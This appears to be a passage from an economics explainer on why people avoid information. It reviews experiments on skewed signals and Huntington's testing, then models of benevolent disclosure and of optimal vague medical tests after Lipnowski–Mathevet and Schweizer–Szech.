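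A convex anticipation function φ can fit the majority if its slope rises at an increasing rate. With φ(x) = x³ and winning worth 1, the clue that confirms wins is worth 0.28 and the clue that confirms losses is worth 0.22. But full revelation is worth 0.5, so this form cannot describe the 30 percent who preferred no information to full revelation. Masatlioglu and colleagues show that a utility function can describe this group if it is concave below the prior and convex above it, and losses matter more than equal gains.

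For example, suppose a participant's prior belief that she has won is 1/2. Relative to how she feels at that prior, knowing she has lost is worth −50 cents to her, a belief of 1/3 is worth −5.6, a belief of 2/3 is worth +4.4, and knowing she has won is worth +40. Full revelation is worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 50 = −5 cents. The clue that confirms losses is worth 0.75 × 4.4 − 0.25 × 50 = −9.2, and the clue that confirms wins is worth 0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 5.6 = +5.8. She would avoid the first two but pay for the clue that confirms wins, because it never makes her certain that she has lost.

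Some people who avoided full information still chose the more informative of two signals when it was positively skewed. In the second experiment, 54 people who had preferred no information to full revelation chose between a positively skewed signal and a less informative symmetric one. If they simply wanted less information, they should have picked the symmetric signal, but 56 percent picked the skewed one. The sample is small, and the researchers could not distinguish the split from chance.

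A survey of 626 adults aged 40 or over gave a similar result for Alzheimer's disease. One gene variant raises the risk of the disease and another lowers it. When offered hypothetical saliva tests, 28 percent declined a test for both variants, 29 percent declined a test for the harmful variant alone, and 24 percent declined a test for the protective one alone. Among those who declined the full test, 19 percent would take the protective-variant test and only 4 percent the harmful-variant test. Usefulness alone should have favored the harmful-variant test, since knowing about a raised risk probably helps more with planning.

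Offering a gentler test can also lead people to pass up a fuller one. In another study by the same researchers, 600 people ranked kinds of feedback on an IQ test. Offering positively skewed feedback as an alternative to full feedback would have raised take-up from 82.2 to 86.5 percent, but 24 percent of those willing to receive full feedback preferred the skewed kind.

### Wishful thinking, image and other people

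The experiments on skewness gave participants the correct posteriors. Outside the laboratory, people may distort their beliefs, as the Huntington's data suggest. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do this in five experiments with 1,714 participants. In the first four, a participant saw a pattern, such as a tilted grating, and earned a bonus for correctly saying which of two types it was. One type brought a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock or a monetary loss. Her answer could not affect the shock or loss, so she had no material reason to favor the safe type.

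Participants identified safe patterns correctly 78.1 percent of the time and threatening ones 69.8 percent of the time. The gap was larger when the patterns were harder to read. Raising the bonus by up to 200 times did not reduce the gap overall, though it helped some people who could improve their accuracy by counting dots. In the fifth experiment, the gap was about 14 points when the researchers described the money at stake as a loss. When they described the same money as a possible gain, participants leaned about 5 points toward pessimism.

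Wishful thinking gives evidence about the slope of a person's feelings with respect to her beliefs, which a Bayesian's choices among signals cannot reveal. Someone who can distort her beliefs would be tempted to think she is safe even if her dread were linear in belief. She might then refuse a test that would not affect any decision, because a definite result would end her optimism. A modeler who assumes she is Bayesian would wrongly infer that her utility is concave.

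Some people may avoid information because knowing it would affect their image. A donor who does not know how little of her gift will arrive, for instance, has an excuse whatever she decides. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2023), Exley and Kessler compared a classic setting for such avoidance with nearly identical ones in which image could play no part. In data from 6,421 subjects, they found that image concerns contribute to avoidance, but substantially less than one might have expected. This gives some support to models in which the receiver cares only about her belief about the state.

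Whether people choose to find out also depends on what they hear others chose. In *Heads in the Sand*, Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025) put participants in groups that might have to listen to distressing screams at the end of the session. Each person could find out immediately whether the screams were coming, and every member who did so made them quieter for the whole group. The researchers told some groups that 80 percent of an earlier group had avoided finding out, and told others 20 percent. Of the participants told the higher figure, 33 percent avoided finding out, compared with 24 percent of those told the lower one.

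Sonderegger and colleagues explain that when others stay ignorant, the bad state becomes worse, so learning about it hurts more. In line with this, participants who heard the high figure expected to feel worse after bad news but no different after good news. About 42 percent of participants always chose to know, and just under 9 percent always avoided knowing. Around 40 percent responded to what others did, half of them by copying avoidance and half by doing the opposite. A sender who publicizes how many people avoid a test may therefore change how much the next person wants to take it.

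### Why most at-risk patients decline

Most participants in these experiments chose to know, while very few people at risk of Huntington's disease took the test.

| Study | Information on offer | Cost of going without it | Share going without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oster and colleagues | Huntington's test | Worse life planning | About 93% over ten years |
| Ganguly and Tasoff | HSV-2 test | $10 and worse health decisions | 12% |
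| Masatlioglu and colleagues | Raffle result, half an hour early | None | 22% to 30% |
| Masatlioglu and colleagues | Alzheimer's gene variants (imaginary test) | Worse life planning | 28% |
| Sonderegger and colleagues | Whether screams are coming | Louder screams | 24% to 33% |

The prior cannot explain the contrast between the raffle and Huntington's disease, because it was 50 percent in both, but it may matter elsewhere. In a third experiment by Masatlioglu and colleagues, some people refused information when their chance of winning was low and wanted it when the chance was high. Among people at risk of Huntington's disease, testing became more common as physical signs accumulated, but the testing rate did not change as people aged without symptoms and their risk fell.

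Ganguly and Tasoff's results suggest that it matters whether the news concerns a prize, as in the raffle, or a disaster, as in the Huntington's test. Yet most people also chose to learn about the screams and did not pay to avoid the herpes tests. Falk and Zimmermann's *Attention and Dread* (2024) likewise found that a majority wanted information sooner, although the preference depended on context, including whether subjects could keep their attention off an unpleasant event, as patients with no symptoms often can for years.

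Larger stakes may be the explanation, but there is little evidence for this. Ganguly and Tasoff asked people about two versions of a fictional disease. Average fear was 4.4 out of 7 for one and 6.1 for the other, but the shares avoiding a test were nearly the same, at 16 and 15 percent. Engelmann and colleagues found that raising a possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious without significantly increasing wishful thinking. Laboratory experiments can't threaten people with anything as bad as Huntington's disease, so neither result settles what happens when the stakes are that high.

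Someone who learns she carries the mutation may live with the knowledge for decades, compared with half an hour for a losing raffle ticket. If feelings build up over time, a longer delay multiplies both the dread after bad news and the worry of not knowing, which makes p larger without changing the sign of its curvature. Delay could still reverse a choice if people also get a single moment of satisfaction from finding out, which might outweigh half an hour of disappointment but not twenty years of dread. This is a conjecture, and Masatlioglu and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how the length of the delay affects preferences for signals.

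The Huntington's study enrolled only untested people, but this selection explains little of its low figure, because Oster and colleagues report similarly low rates among people at risk generally. The survey figures are more doubtful, because people are more willing to take imaginary tests than real ones. In the Alzheimer's survey, 72 percent said they would take the full test, but Oster and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 25 percent of people with a family history of the disease were interested in testing.

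The default probably matters too, because a laboratory participant has to choose, while a patient who does nothing stays untested. Tasoff suggested to Claremont Graduate University that including tests in an annual physical might reduce avoidance. The long delay, the bad news at stake and the default seem the most likely reasons for the gap. No experiment has varied all three, so their relative importance is unknown.

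### Estimating one receiver's preferences

Because these results vary so much, an average is a poor guide to a particular receiver, and it is better to ask her directly. Someone else's guess may be no better than the average. *Risk taking on behalf of others* (Cappelen, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) found that people choosing gambles for others gave more weight to their own attitudes to risk than to the attitudes they believed the others had.

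Adding a linear term to p doesn't change a person's choice among signals, so a modeler can set p(0) = p(1) = 0 without loss of generality. The most she would pay to avoid full revelation of something she can't act on is then p at her prior. If that amount is positive, p is concave on the whole, though it may be convex over part of the range.

Three prices, one for full revelation and two for partial signals, can show roughly where a person's attitude to information changes. The raffle participant who likes the clue that confirms wins but avoids full revelation would pay 5 cents to avoid it, so p(1/2) = 5. With probability 3/4, the clue that confirms wins lowers her belief that she won to 1/3. That clue is worth 5.8 cents to her, so 0.75 × p(1/3) − 5 = 5.8, and p(1/3) = 14.4. Similarly, the clue that confirms losses is worth −9.2 cents, which gives p(2/3) = −5.6. Plotted at 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3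 and 1, the values are 0, 14.4, 5, −5.6 and 0. The curve bends downward at 1/3 and 1/2 and upward at 2/3, so her attitude changes somewhere between 1/2 and 2/3.

Real answers are noisy. When Masatlioglu and colleagues gave people two choices each between positively and negatively skewed information, the two answers agreed only 65 to 79 percent of the time, so researchers need to repeat each question. The estimates also apply only at the prior the researcher tested, because a person's feelings may depend on her initial belief.

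The size of p relative to the decision remains to be measured. A researcher who can't make the information useless can find the receiver's dislike of knowing by adding the information's instrumental value to the smallest payment that would make her accept it. People who declined the full Alzheimer's test said they would need about $40 on average to take it. If one of them needed $40 and the result would have been worth $100 to her plans, her dislike of knowing comes to $140, and she would take the test unpaid only if its practical value rose above $140.

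## Advising someone whose interests you share

An adviser who knows how a receiver feels about her beliefs and what she has to decide can work out her maximized utility U(ν), the payoff from her best action at each belief ν. If he wants only what is best for her, he chooses the signal whose posteriors give the highest average U. Lipnowski and Mathevet (working paper 2015, journal version 2018) study this benevolent sender in the paper that classified attitudes to information as psychological or behavioral.

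The adviser should tell everything to a behaviorally information-loving receiver, whose U is convex, and nothing to a behaviorally information-averse one, whose U is concave. Anyone who is psychologically information-loving, such as the person with multiplier preferences, should therefore hear everything.

For any other receiver, the adviser finds the concave envelope of U. Suppose a receiver must guess whether the state is 0 or 1. She loses 1 if she guesses wrong and gets utility kν(1 − ν) from uncertainty, so U(ν) = kν(1 − ν) − min(ν, 1 − ν). Let k = 1.5 and the prior be 0.5.

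| Signal | Possible beliefs | Enjoyment of uncertainty | Chance of a wrong guess | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| Reveals everything | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Names the true state five times in six | 1/6 or 5/6 | 0.208 | 0.167 | 0.042 |

U peaks at 1/6 and 5/6 and dips between them. The envelope replaces the dip with a flat line joining the peaks, so the best signal moves her belief to either 1/6 or 5/6. If her prior were below 1/6 or above 5/6, U would equal its envelope there and the adviser should stay silent.

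### When telling someone what to do fails

The best signal in this example has one message for each action, so the adviser could just say "guess 0" or "guess 1". In the standard model, a sender never needs more than one message per action. Suppose two messages lead the receiver to choose the same action. Her payoffs are linear in her belief, so an action that is best at two beliefs is also best at any average of them. The sender can therefore merge the two messages into one recommendation, and the receiver will follow it. Economists call this result the revelation principle.

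It fails when payoffs bend. Lipnowski and Mathevet's example has a receiver who chooses a = 0 or a = 1 and gets

u(a, ν) = a[ν(1 − ν) − 1/9].

For example, a fan might be deciding whether to watch a recording of last night's match. Watching (a = 1) lowers her payoff by 1/9 through lost sleep. Her enjoyment depends on how unsure she is about who won, and equals ν(1 − ν), where ν is her belief that the home team won. Her prior belief is 0.6. A signal moves it to 0.1 with probability 3/8 or to 0.9 with probability 5/8. At either belief, her enjoyment would be 0.09, which is less than 1/9, so she goes to bed.

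Now suppose her adviser replaces both messages with the advice they lead to, "don't watch". He gives this advice whoever won, so she learns nothing from it and her belief stays at 0.6. At that belief, ν(1 − ν) is 0.24, and she stays up to watch. The advice fails because she prefers bed in two separate ranges of belief, below 0.127 and above 0.873, and the average of her beliefs after the two original messages falls between them, where she prefers the match.

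### Why recommendations still work for a benevolent adviser

Lipnowski and Mathevet prove that if the sender is benevolent and the receiver is psychologically information-averse, some optimal signal consists only of recommendations that the receiver is willing to follow. The 2018 abstract gives the same result for someone who dislikes information but can use it.

The proof starts from any optimal signal and replaces each message with a recommendation to take the action she would have chosen after it. Suppose first that she obeys. She then acts as before but may know less, because messages that led to the same action are now merged. With her actions fixed, a psychologically averse person is never worse off knowing less, so obeying leaves her at least as well off as the original signal did.

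Suppose instead that after some recommendation she would strictly prefer to do something else. Disobeying would then give her more than obeying, and so more than the original signal did. That is impossible because the original signal was already the best for her. So she is willing to obey, and the recommendations are optimal too.

The contradiction arises only because the sender's best signal is also the receiver's best signal. If the fan's husband wants the television off, he can get his way every time by telling her the score, since she then has no reason to watch. If he can only make recommendations that she will follow, he can keep her from watching at most about 63 percent of the time. She gains from ignoring "don't watch", but no contradiction follows, because telling her the score was best for him and not for her. A friend who cared about her evening would not tell her the score, since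 that gives her 0 and silence gives her 0.24 − 0.11 = 0.13.

Aversion to information also matters to the proof. Suppose a curious person has only one available action and a payoff of −ν(1 − ν). The adviser can only recommend that action, which tells her nothing, but she would rather know the state.

The argument also gives a way to improve a signal that has finitely many messages. The adviser replaces the messages with recommendations, checks whether the receiver would follow them, and if not, replaces them with what she would do instead. Each round leaves fewer messages, so the process must end. In the match example, the messages that lead to beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9 merge into "don't watch". She would watch anyway, so the adviser ends up saying "watch".

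A doctor may not need to explain what a test implies about every possible diagnosis; he can just tell the patient to change her diet. She can still infer something about her diagnosis from the advice, and if each diagnosis calls for a different action, the recommendation can reveal which one she has.

### Posterior covers

The theorem narrows the search but doesn't identify which recommendations to make. The envelope identifies them, but drawing it requires knowing U at every belief, and it can't be graphed when there are more than a few states. Lipnowski and Mathevet's method of posterior covers often reduces the problem to a handful of beliefs. The method is simplest when there are two states and the payoff splits into a feeling p(ν) and an ordinary payoff.

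1. Divide the range of beliefs into intervals on which p is convex. A straight line counts as convex.
2. Keep only the beliefs that never lie strictly inside one of these intervals.
3. Find the receiver's best action and payoff at each belief that remains.
4. Choose probabilities for those beliefs that average to the prior and give the highest average payoff.

The intervals form the posterior cover, and the beliefs left after step 2 are its outer points. Step 2 relies on the best ordinary payoff being convex in beliefs, which holds because free information never hurts a standard decision maker. Adding this payoff to p leaves U convex on each interval. If a signal would leave the receiver strictly inside an interval, the adviser can give her more information that moves her to one end or the other, and she does at least as well on average. Step 4 is a linear program, which computers solve easily.

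With more states, the intervals become convex regions and the outer points are their corners. If the payoff does not split into two parts, the adviser finds a cover for each action and uses the regions where the covers overlap.

The method requires shared interests because it assumes that the sender's payoff is U. In the courtroom, the judge has no feelings about her beliefs, so p is zero and the range from 0 to 1 is a single interval with outer points 0 and 1. A clerk who wants fair verdicts therefore reveals everything. But the prosecutor's best signal sometimes leaves the judge with a belief of 0.5, which the method would exclude.

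The method also helps little when p is concave everywhere. The guesser's kν(1 − ν) is not convex on any interval, so step 2 eliminates nothing and the adviser still needs the envelope.

### Someone who dislikes changing her mind

Suppose the receiver loses ρ times the distance between her posterior and her prior μ. Then p is linear on each side of μ, so the outer points are 0, μ and 1. A signal that produces only these beliefs reveals everything with some probability and nothing otherwise. Its value is a weighted average of the values of full disclosure and no disclosure, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, and the adviser should tell her everything or nothing.

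The example of the woman considering treatment shows where the switch occurs. Her prior is 0.2, and full disclosure has an instrumental value of 0.4. If she dislikes changing her mind instead of feeling dread, we can compare full disclosure with a partial test that leaves her belief at 0 or 0.8.

| Test | Instrumental value | Average change in belief | Total value if ρ = 1 | Total value if ρ = 1.5 |
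|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Full | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.08 | −0.08 |

The adviser should reveal everything if ρ is below 0.4/0.32 = 1.25, and nothing if it is above. The same reasoning applies to Lipnowski and Mathevet's politician, who should get either all the expert advice or none before a public decision such as whether to go to war.

This advice depends heavily on the penalty being proportional to distance. Suppose small changes of mind barely bother the patient and large ones bother her a lot, so that she loses 2.5 times the squared distance. Her penalty from full disclosure is then 2.5 × 0.16 = 0.4, which equals its instrumental value, so she is indifferent between it and silence. But she prefers a test that leaves her belief at 0.1 or 0.9 to both, because its instrumental value is 0.2 and its penalty is only 0.175. Before using the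 all-or-nothing rule, an adviser would have to measure whether her discomfort grows in proportion to the change in her belief or faster, because knowing that she dislikes changing her mind doesn't settle this.

### The tempted saver

If a saver is tempted by a holiday in Hawaii, his adviser should tell him everything about the return on his investment, since that news doesn't tempt him. A weather forecast can tempt him and is no use to his rational side, but telling him part of it can still be better than telling him nothing.

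Suppose the chance of rain is 0.4 and his rational side values investing 0.5 more than the holiday. If the adviser says nothing, he invests, and the effort of self-control takes away 0.2, leaving him with 0.3. If the adviser gives him a perfect forecast, he invests when it will rain and gets 0.5. When the weather will be fine, the self-control needed to invest would take away 1, so he takes the holiday and gets 0. His average with the forecast is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is less than the 0.3 he gets without it.

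His psychological term is min(ν, 1 − ν), where ν is the probability he assigns to rain. The term is linear on either side of 0.5, so the outer points are 0, 0.5 and 1, where his payoffs are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The adviser wants his belief to be 0.5 as often as possible, since his payoff there is the same as when he is certain of rain, and a belief of 0.5 can be induced more often because his beliefs must average to the prior. The best signal moves his belief to 0.5 with probability 0.8 and to 0 with probability 0.2.

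The adviser can implement this policy by recommending the holiday one time in three when the weather will be perfect, and recommending investment in all other cases. A saver who is told to take the holiday knows that the weather will be fine, and he goes. If he is told to invest, he thinks rain is as likely as not, so the holiday no longer tempts him and investing takes no self-control. His average payoff is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Compared with silence, he gives up an investment worth 0.5 one time in five but avoids a self-control loss of 0.2.

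These are the same two posteriors, 0 and 0.5, that the prosecutor gives the judge. The prosecutor blurs the evidence to win convictions, while the adviser blurs the forecast for the saver's own good, so a signal's form does not reveal whose interests it serves.

Lipnowski and Mathevet state the example for any non-negative value of investing, but the adviser strictly gains from partial disclosure only if that value is between 0 and 1. If it is 1 or more, the saver would invest even if he were certain of sunshine, and the adviser can do no better than staying silent.

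They also sketch how the method works with more options. A saver can invest in an exporter, which profits if the dollar falls, invest in an importer, which profits if it rises, or spend the money on a trip to Europe, which is cheaper if the dollar rises. Suppose his rational side gains 1 from the right firm, loses 1 from the wrong one and gets nothing from the trip. His tempted side gets nothing from the right firm and loses 1 from the wrong one, while the trip gives it 1 if the dollar rises and −4 if it falls. As the probability of a rise increases, the most tempting option changes from the exporter to the importer at 0.5 and from the importer to the trip at 0.75.

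| Chance that the dollar rises | Best action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exporter | 1 |
| 0.5 | Either firm | 0 |
| 0.75 | Importer | 0.5 |
| 1 | Importer or trip | 0 |

With a prior of 0.5, full disclosure gives him an average of 0.5. The best signal moves his belief to 0 with probability 1/3 and to 0.75 with probability 2/3, which gives him 0.67. At 0.75, the importer and the trip tempt him equally, so he can invest in the importer without a struggle. In the words of the 2018 abstract, such a person "should not know what he is missing".

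### How much to tell a more averse person

It seems natural to tell less to someone who dislikes information more. In their working paper, Lipnowski and Mathevet call one person more information-averse than another if she prefers the less informative of two signals whenever the other does. This requirement is weak, because most pairs of signals can't be ranked by informativeness. It still implies that, unless the less averse person is behaviorally information-loving, the more averse person's U equals a non-negative multiple of the other's plus a concave function.

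With two states, the natural advice is right. In the guessing example, raising k adds a concave function to U. For k up to 1, the adviser should reveal everything. For larger k and a prior of 0.5, the best posteriors are (k − 1)/2k and (k + 1)/2k. These are 1/6 and 5/6 when k is 1.5, and 1/3 and 2/3 when k is 3. As k rises, the posteriors move steadily toward the prior but never reach it.

Lipnowski and Mathevet suggest a practical use. If a father is more averse than a mother to learning the sex of their unborn child, the doctor can give the mother the signal that is best for her. She then has enough information to give the father the one that is best for him.

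This can go wrong when there is more than one thing to learn. In the paper's counterexample, a receiver faces two unrelated yes-or-no questions, which makes four states. Let x₁ and x₂ measure how much she knows about each, from −1 if she has learned nothing to 1 if she is certain. One receiver's payoff is −½(x₁² + x₂² + x₁x₂), which is highest when both measures are 0. A more averse receiver has the same payoff minus x₁/5, because she has an extra dislike of learning about question 1. Her best levels are −0.27 for question 1 and +0.13 for question 2, so she wants to learn more about question 2 than the first receiver does.

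She should therefore hear less about question 1 but more about question 2. Because of the term x₁x₂, the more she knows about one question, the less she welcomes knowledge about the other, so learning less about question 1 makes learning about question 2 easier to bear. Neither person's best signal is more informative than the other's, so the less averse person could not use their own signal to pass on what the more averse person should hear.

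The problem extends beyond this example. In *The comparative statics of persuasion*, Curello and Sinander (2022) study when a change in the sender's payoff leads to a more informative signal. Their results imply that if each person has a single best signal, the more averse person's is never strictly more informative. With two states, hers is always at most as informative as the other's. But if payoffs can depend on several features of a belief, this ranking is not guaranteed across all priors unless the more averse person's payoff is convex or concave throughout, in which case the adviser would tell her everything or nothing anyway.

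Having several things to learn also complicates advice from someone who cares about the receiver's decisions but not the mental effort behind them. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a teacher who wants a student to do well in an exam. The student finds learning an effort and can ignore part of what she offers. With two possible answers, the teacher should offer all her information, because anything he learns helps him tell the two apart. With three (true, false and uncertain), he may focus on the wrong distinctions. If attention takes fairly little effort, she may do better to present some true or false statements as uncertain. If it takes more, she should exaggerate by stressing only one side of some uncertain statements.

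### What this implies for mandatory disclosure

Many laws require sellers, lenders and doctors to disclose what they know. In the standard model, a benevolent regulator would make them disclose everything. If people also have feelings about their beliefs, the regulator might do better by requiring less, though how much better varies. For the guesser with k = 1.5, full disclosure provides three quarters of the gain that the best signal provides over no disclosure. The saver's payoff is 0.3 when uninformed and 0.2 when fully informed, so forcing the forecast on him would be worse than no disclosure.

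There is still a good case for full transparency. The results in favor of withholding assume an adviser who wants only what is best for the receiver, but disclosure laws exist largely because sellers often have other aims. If a company could satisfy the law with a recommendation instead of the information itself, it would recommend its own product. To withhold the right information, the adviser must also know each receiver's preferences. If advisers withheld useful information from everyone, people who want to know would make worse decisions, and they were the majority in most of the experiments.

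At every belief that an optimal signal produces, U equals its envelope, so no further information could make the receiver better off on average. Suppose the tempted saver has heard "invest" and can look up the forecast. Looking would lower his expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.25, so he won't look. In the model, a legal right to see everything doesn't harm someone who is getting the right advice, and it protects someone whose adviser is mistaken or dishonest. This also supports a duty to make information available more than a duty to make people read it.

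People may not have the self-control that this argument assumes. *Information and Temptation* (2023) reports an experiment in which some participants automatically saw a first signal. Unfavorable partial information weakened their resolve to avoid the rest. The paper suggests that bad news makes it harder to keep thinking wishfully about the consequences of a selfish choice, and concludes that it may sometimes be better not to produce such information. An adviser who gives a partial warning while the rest of the information remains available may therefore end up disclosing everything.

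Making information hard to miss can also do harm beyond the discomfort of knowing. According to the abstract of *When Disclosure Works Too Well*, Kricheli-Katz and Marotta-Wurgler's study of mandated disclosure, prominent disclosure often made consumers' decisions more accurate. But when consumers had to choose between lower fees and getting their money immediately, it made low-income consumers more likely than high-income ones to choose high-fee cards with immediate access. It also raised reported stress among financially vulnerable participants, who kept choosing immediate access even when fees took up to 40 percent of the card's value. In Lipnowski and Mathevet's model, the receiver can feel stress, but she always chooses what is best for her given that feeling. If stress leads people to choose badly, the model leaves out part of the harm.

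A transparency law doesn't necessarily prevent an adviser from tailoring information. Lipnowski and Mathevet point out that if patients have a right to their laboratory results, a doctor still decides which tests to order. The law stops her from hiding the result of a test she has ordered, and this gives her the commitment that the model assumes. She could not promise to keep a clear-cut result vague, but she could limit what the patient learns by ordering a test that cannot produce a clear-cut result.

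## Designing a medical test that people fear

Schweizer and Szech (2017), in *Optimal Revelation of Life-Changing Information*, study what a doctor should leave unclear when a test cannot give a clear-cut answer to a patient at risk of a severe genetic disease such as Huntington's. The doctor wants what is best for the patient, and neither of them knows whether she carries the mutation. For a wide class of patients, the best test has two possible results. One shows that the patient is certainly healthy, and the other means that she is probably ill but leaves some hope.

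### What the patient gains and loses

Let b be the patient's belief that she is healthy, so a higher b is better news. Once she has the result, she settles on a life plan y between 0 and 1. A plan of 1 suits someone who will stay healthy, and a plan of 0 suits someone who will fall ill at about 40 and may want to travel early or live near family. Let x be 1 if she is healthy and 0 if she is ill. A plan that doesn't fit her health costs her (x − y)². Her payoff at belief b is

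V(b) = θU_a(b) + (1 − θ)u*_p(b).

Her anticipatory utility, U_a, rises with b and is concave, so by itself it would make her refuse any test. The planning term u*_p is convex because information never hurts an ordinary decision such as planning. With the squared loss, her best plan is y = b, which leaves an expected loss of b(1 − b), so u*_p(b) = −b(1 − b). The weight θ, between 0 and 1, is how much her feelings count relative to her plans. Her physical well-being can be ignored because no test changes it on average.

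### Why good news is exact and bad news is vague

The best test again comes from a concave envelope, this time that of V. With two states, the test never needs more than two results, because a straight segment of the envelope has only two ends.

Schweizer and Szech assume that V is concave up to some belief and convex above it. In the convex range the patient gains from more information, so if a good result left her 90 percent sure that she is healthy, telling her more would make her better off. The good result must therefore make her certain that she is healthy. In the concave range more information can hurt, so the bad result should leave her uncertain, at the belief b_t where a line from the point (1, V(1)) just touches the graph of V.

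If the prior p is at or below b_t, the doctor should offer no test. If p is above b_t, the test clears each healthy patient with probability (p − b_t)/[p(1 − b_t)], gives the other healthy patients a false alarm, and never clears an ill patient.

V has this shape if U_a becomes less concave as b rises, so that losing a little hope hurts most when little hope is left. The second derivative of V, θU_a″(b) + 2(1 − θ), then increases with b, so it can change sign only once, from negative to positive. The doctor should keep the bad result vague if V is steeper at b = 0 than the straight line from (0, V(0)) to (1, V(1)). Otherwise b_t is 0 and the doctor should reveal everything.

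For a patient who most minds losing near-certainty of good health, the same reasoning can make the opposite test optimal, with an exact bad result and a vague good one. The best design therefore depends on how patients feel. Participants in the raffle experiments preferred positive skew, which supports Schweizer and Szech's assumption, though the stakes were small.

### A worked case

Let U_a(b) = √b and θ = 1/2, so that V(b) = ½√b − ½b(1 − b). This is concave below b = 0.25 and convex above. A test that clears some healthy patients and leaves everyone else at belief b is worth V(1) − m(1 − p), where m is the slope of the line joining the two points on the graph. Writing s for √b, the slope simplifies to

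m = ½[s² + 1/(1 + s)].

The best test minimizes m. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2s = 1/(1 + s)², or s(1 + s)² = ½. The solution is s ≈ 0.297, so b_t ≈ 0.088.

Among 1,000 patients with a prior of 1/2, 500 are healthy. The test clears about 452 of them, or 90 percent. The other 48 get the same result as the 500 who are ill, so a patient with that result has an 8.8 percent chance of being healthy. Each patient's expected utility before the test is 0.285, compared with 0.25 under full disclosure and 0.229 with no test.

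For other values of θ, the condition becomes s(1 + s)² = θ/[2(1 − θ)].

| Weight on feelings, θ | Belief in health after a bad result | Share of healthy people cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 6% |

When θ exceeds about 0.805, a patient with even odds is better off without any test. Schweizer and Szech prove that putting more weight on planning never makes the best test less informative, whatever the shapes of the two terms.

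Schweizer and Szech reach the same design even if the information doesn't help the patient plan, by assuming that she misperceives probabilities. People often feel that the step from 90 to 100 percent is much larger than the step from 50 to 60. If w(b) is how likely good health feels at belief b, and her utility is w(b), then V is again concave at first and convex later. With a standard weighting function and parameter values that they cite as plausible, the best test at even odds clears about 92 percent of healthy patients and leaves everyone else with a belief of about 8 percent that they are healthy. These figures are close to those in the worked case.

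### A patient who can't act on bad news

Lipnowski and Mathevet derive a similar test from a different problem. Their patient has the payoff of the receiver who enjoys uncertainty but wants an accurate guess, with k = 1/2. Her action a measures how drastically she responds, and ideally it would equal ν, her belief that she is ill. If she could choose any response from 0 to 1, she would want to know everything. But the strongest available response is a = 3/5, so news that raises her belief above 60 percent causes distress that she can't offset by responding more strongly.

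For priors below about 85 percent, the best test tells some healthy patients that they are healthy and leaves everyone else with an 85 percent risk. In general, this risk is the smaller of 1 and the cap divided by √k. At a prior of 1/2, the test clears 82 percent of healthy patients, and the payoff is −0.074, compared with −0.080 under full disclosure and −0.125 with no test. The test is better than silence even when the prior is already above 60 percent. At a prior of 0.7, the payoff is −0.104 with the test and −0.115 without it, because the chance of being cleared outweighs the harm from worse news.

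The doctor would tell a cleared patient to do nothing and advise everyone else to take drastic steps, such as never smoking again. Some healthy patients would then give up smoking unnecessarily.

If k is 0.36 or less, the patient dislikes information so mildly that the doctor should reveal everything at any prior. Even then, at a prior of 0.8, a partial test that could only move her risk to 70 or 90 percent would be worse than no test, because she would respond the same way to either result.

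### Pooled blood and menus of tests

Schweizer and Szech describe how a laboratory can produce a test of this kind by mixing blood samples from two people at risk. If the mixture is free of the mutation, both are healthy; otherwise, at least one is a carrier. Blood banks already screen pooled donations this way to save money.

If two unrelated people each have even odds of being healthy, the tube is clean a quarter of the time. When it isn't clean, each person has a one-in-three chance of being healthy. These probabilities match those for the raffle clue that confirmed half of all wins, which was more popular than full revelation.

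The choice of partner determines how precise the test is. A healthy patient gets a clean result exactly when her partner is also healthy, so the share of healthy patients cleared equals the partner's chance of being healthy. Someone whose grandparent had Huntington's and whose parent has not been tested has a 75 percent chance of being healthy. Pairing the patient with an unrelated person in that position would give her a test that clears 75 percent of healthy patients.

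With pooling, the patient learns that the mutation was hers if her partner later takes the exact test and turns out to be healthy. A computer can avoid this by discarding one sample in ten at random, reporting "not cleared" for it, and testing the rest exactly. This clears 90 percent of healthy patients without involving anyone else.

The doctor may not know how much a patient fears bad news. Schweizer and Szech suggest offering the exact test alongside a few vaguer ones that clear, for example, 25, 50 or 75 percent of healthy people. The patient chooses, so the doctor doesn't have to measure θ or U_a. The table lists the value of each test to the patient in the worked case, at even odds.

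| Test | Belief in health after a bad result | Value to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.229 |
| Clears 25% of healthy people | 0.43 | 0.242 |
| Clears 50% | 0.33 | 0.258 |
| Clears 75% | 0.20 | 0.277 |
| Clears 90% (the best) | 0.09 | 0.285 |
| Exact | 0 | 0.250 |

From the short menu she would pick the 75 percent test, which gives her about three quarters of the best test's gain over the exact test. If it did not clear her, she could then take the 50 percent test. Together the two tests clear 87.5 percent of healthy people, and their value is within 0.001 of the maximum. A doctor who is unsure of a patient's preferences should start with the vaguer test, because the patient can always ask for more information later but can't unlearn an exact result.

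A menu can also draw people away from the exact test, as happened in the IQ experiment. In Schweizer and Szech's model, the patient loses nothing by switching, because she picks what is best for her. But the switch matters if other people depend on what she learns.

### Can these feelings explain who gets tested?

Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, argue that if a Bayesian with utility over beliefs likes the full test best among all possible tests whenever she is nearly sure she is healthy, she must like it best at every prior. By this argument, she cannot welcome the test when she is fairly sure she is healthy but avoid it when she fears the worst, though that pattern seems natural.

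Adding a straight line to V changes no choice between tests, so for the proof we can set V to 0 at b = 0 and b = 1. The full test is then worth 0 at every prior. For any belief x between 0 and 1, a patient whose prior is close enough to 1 can be given a test that leads only to x or to certainty of health. The value of this test is the chance of reaching x times V(x). She likes the full test at least as much, so V(x) cannot be positive. This holds for every x, so no test beats the full one at any prior. The same argument shows that if the full test is her least favorite near one extreme, it is her least favorite at every prior.

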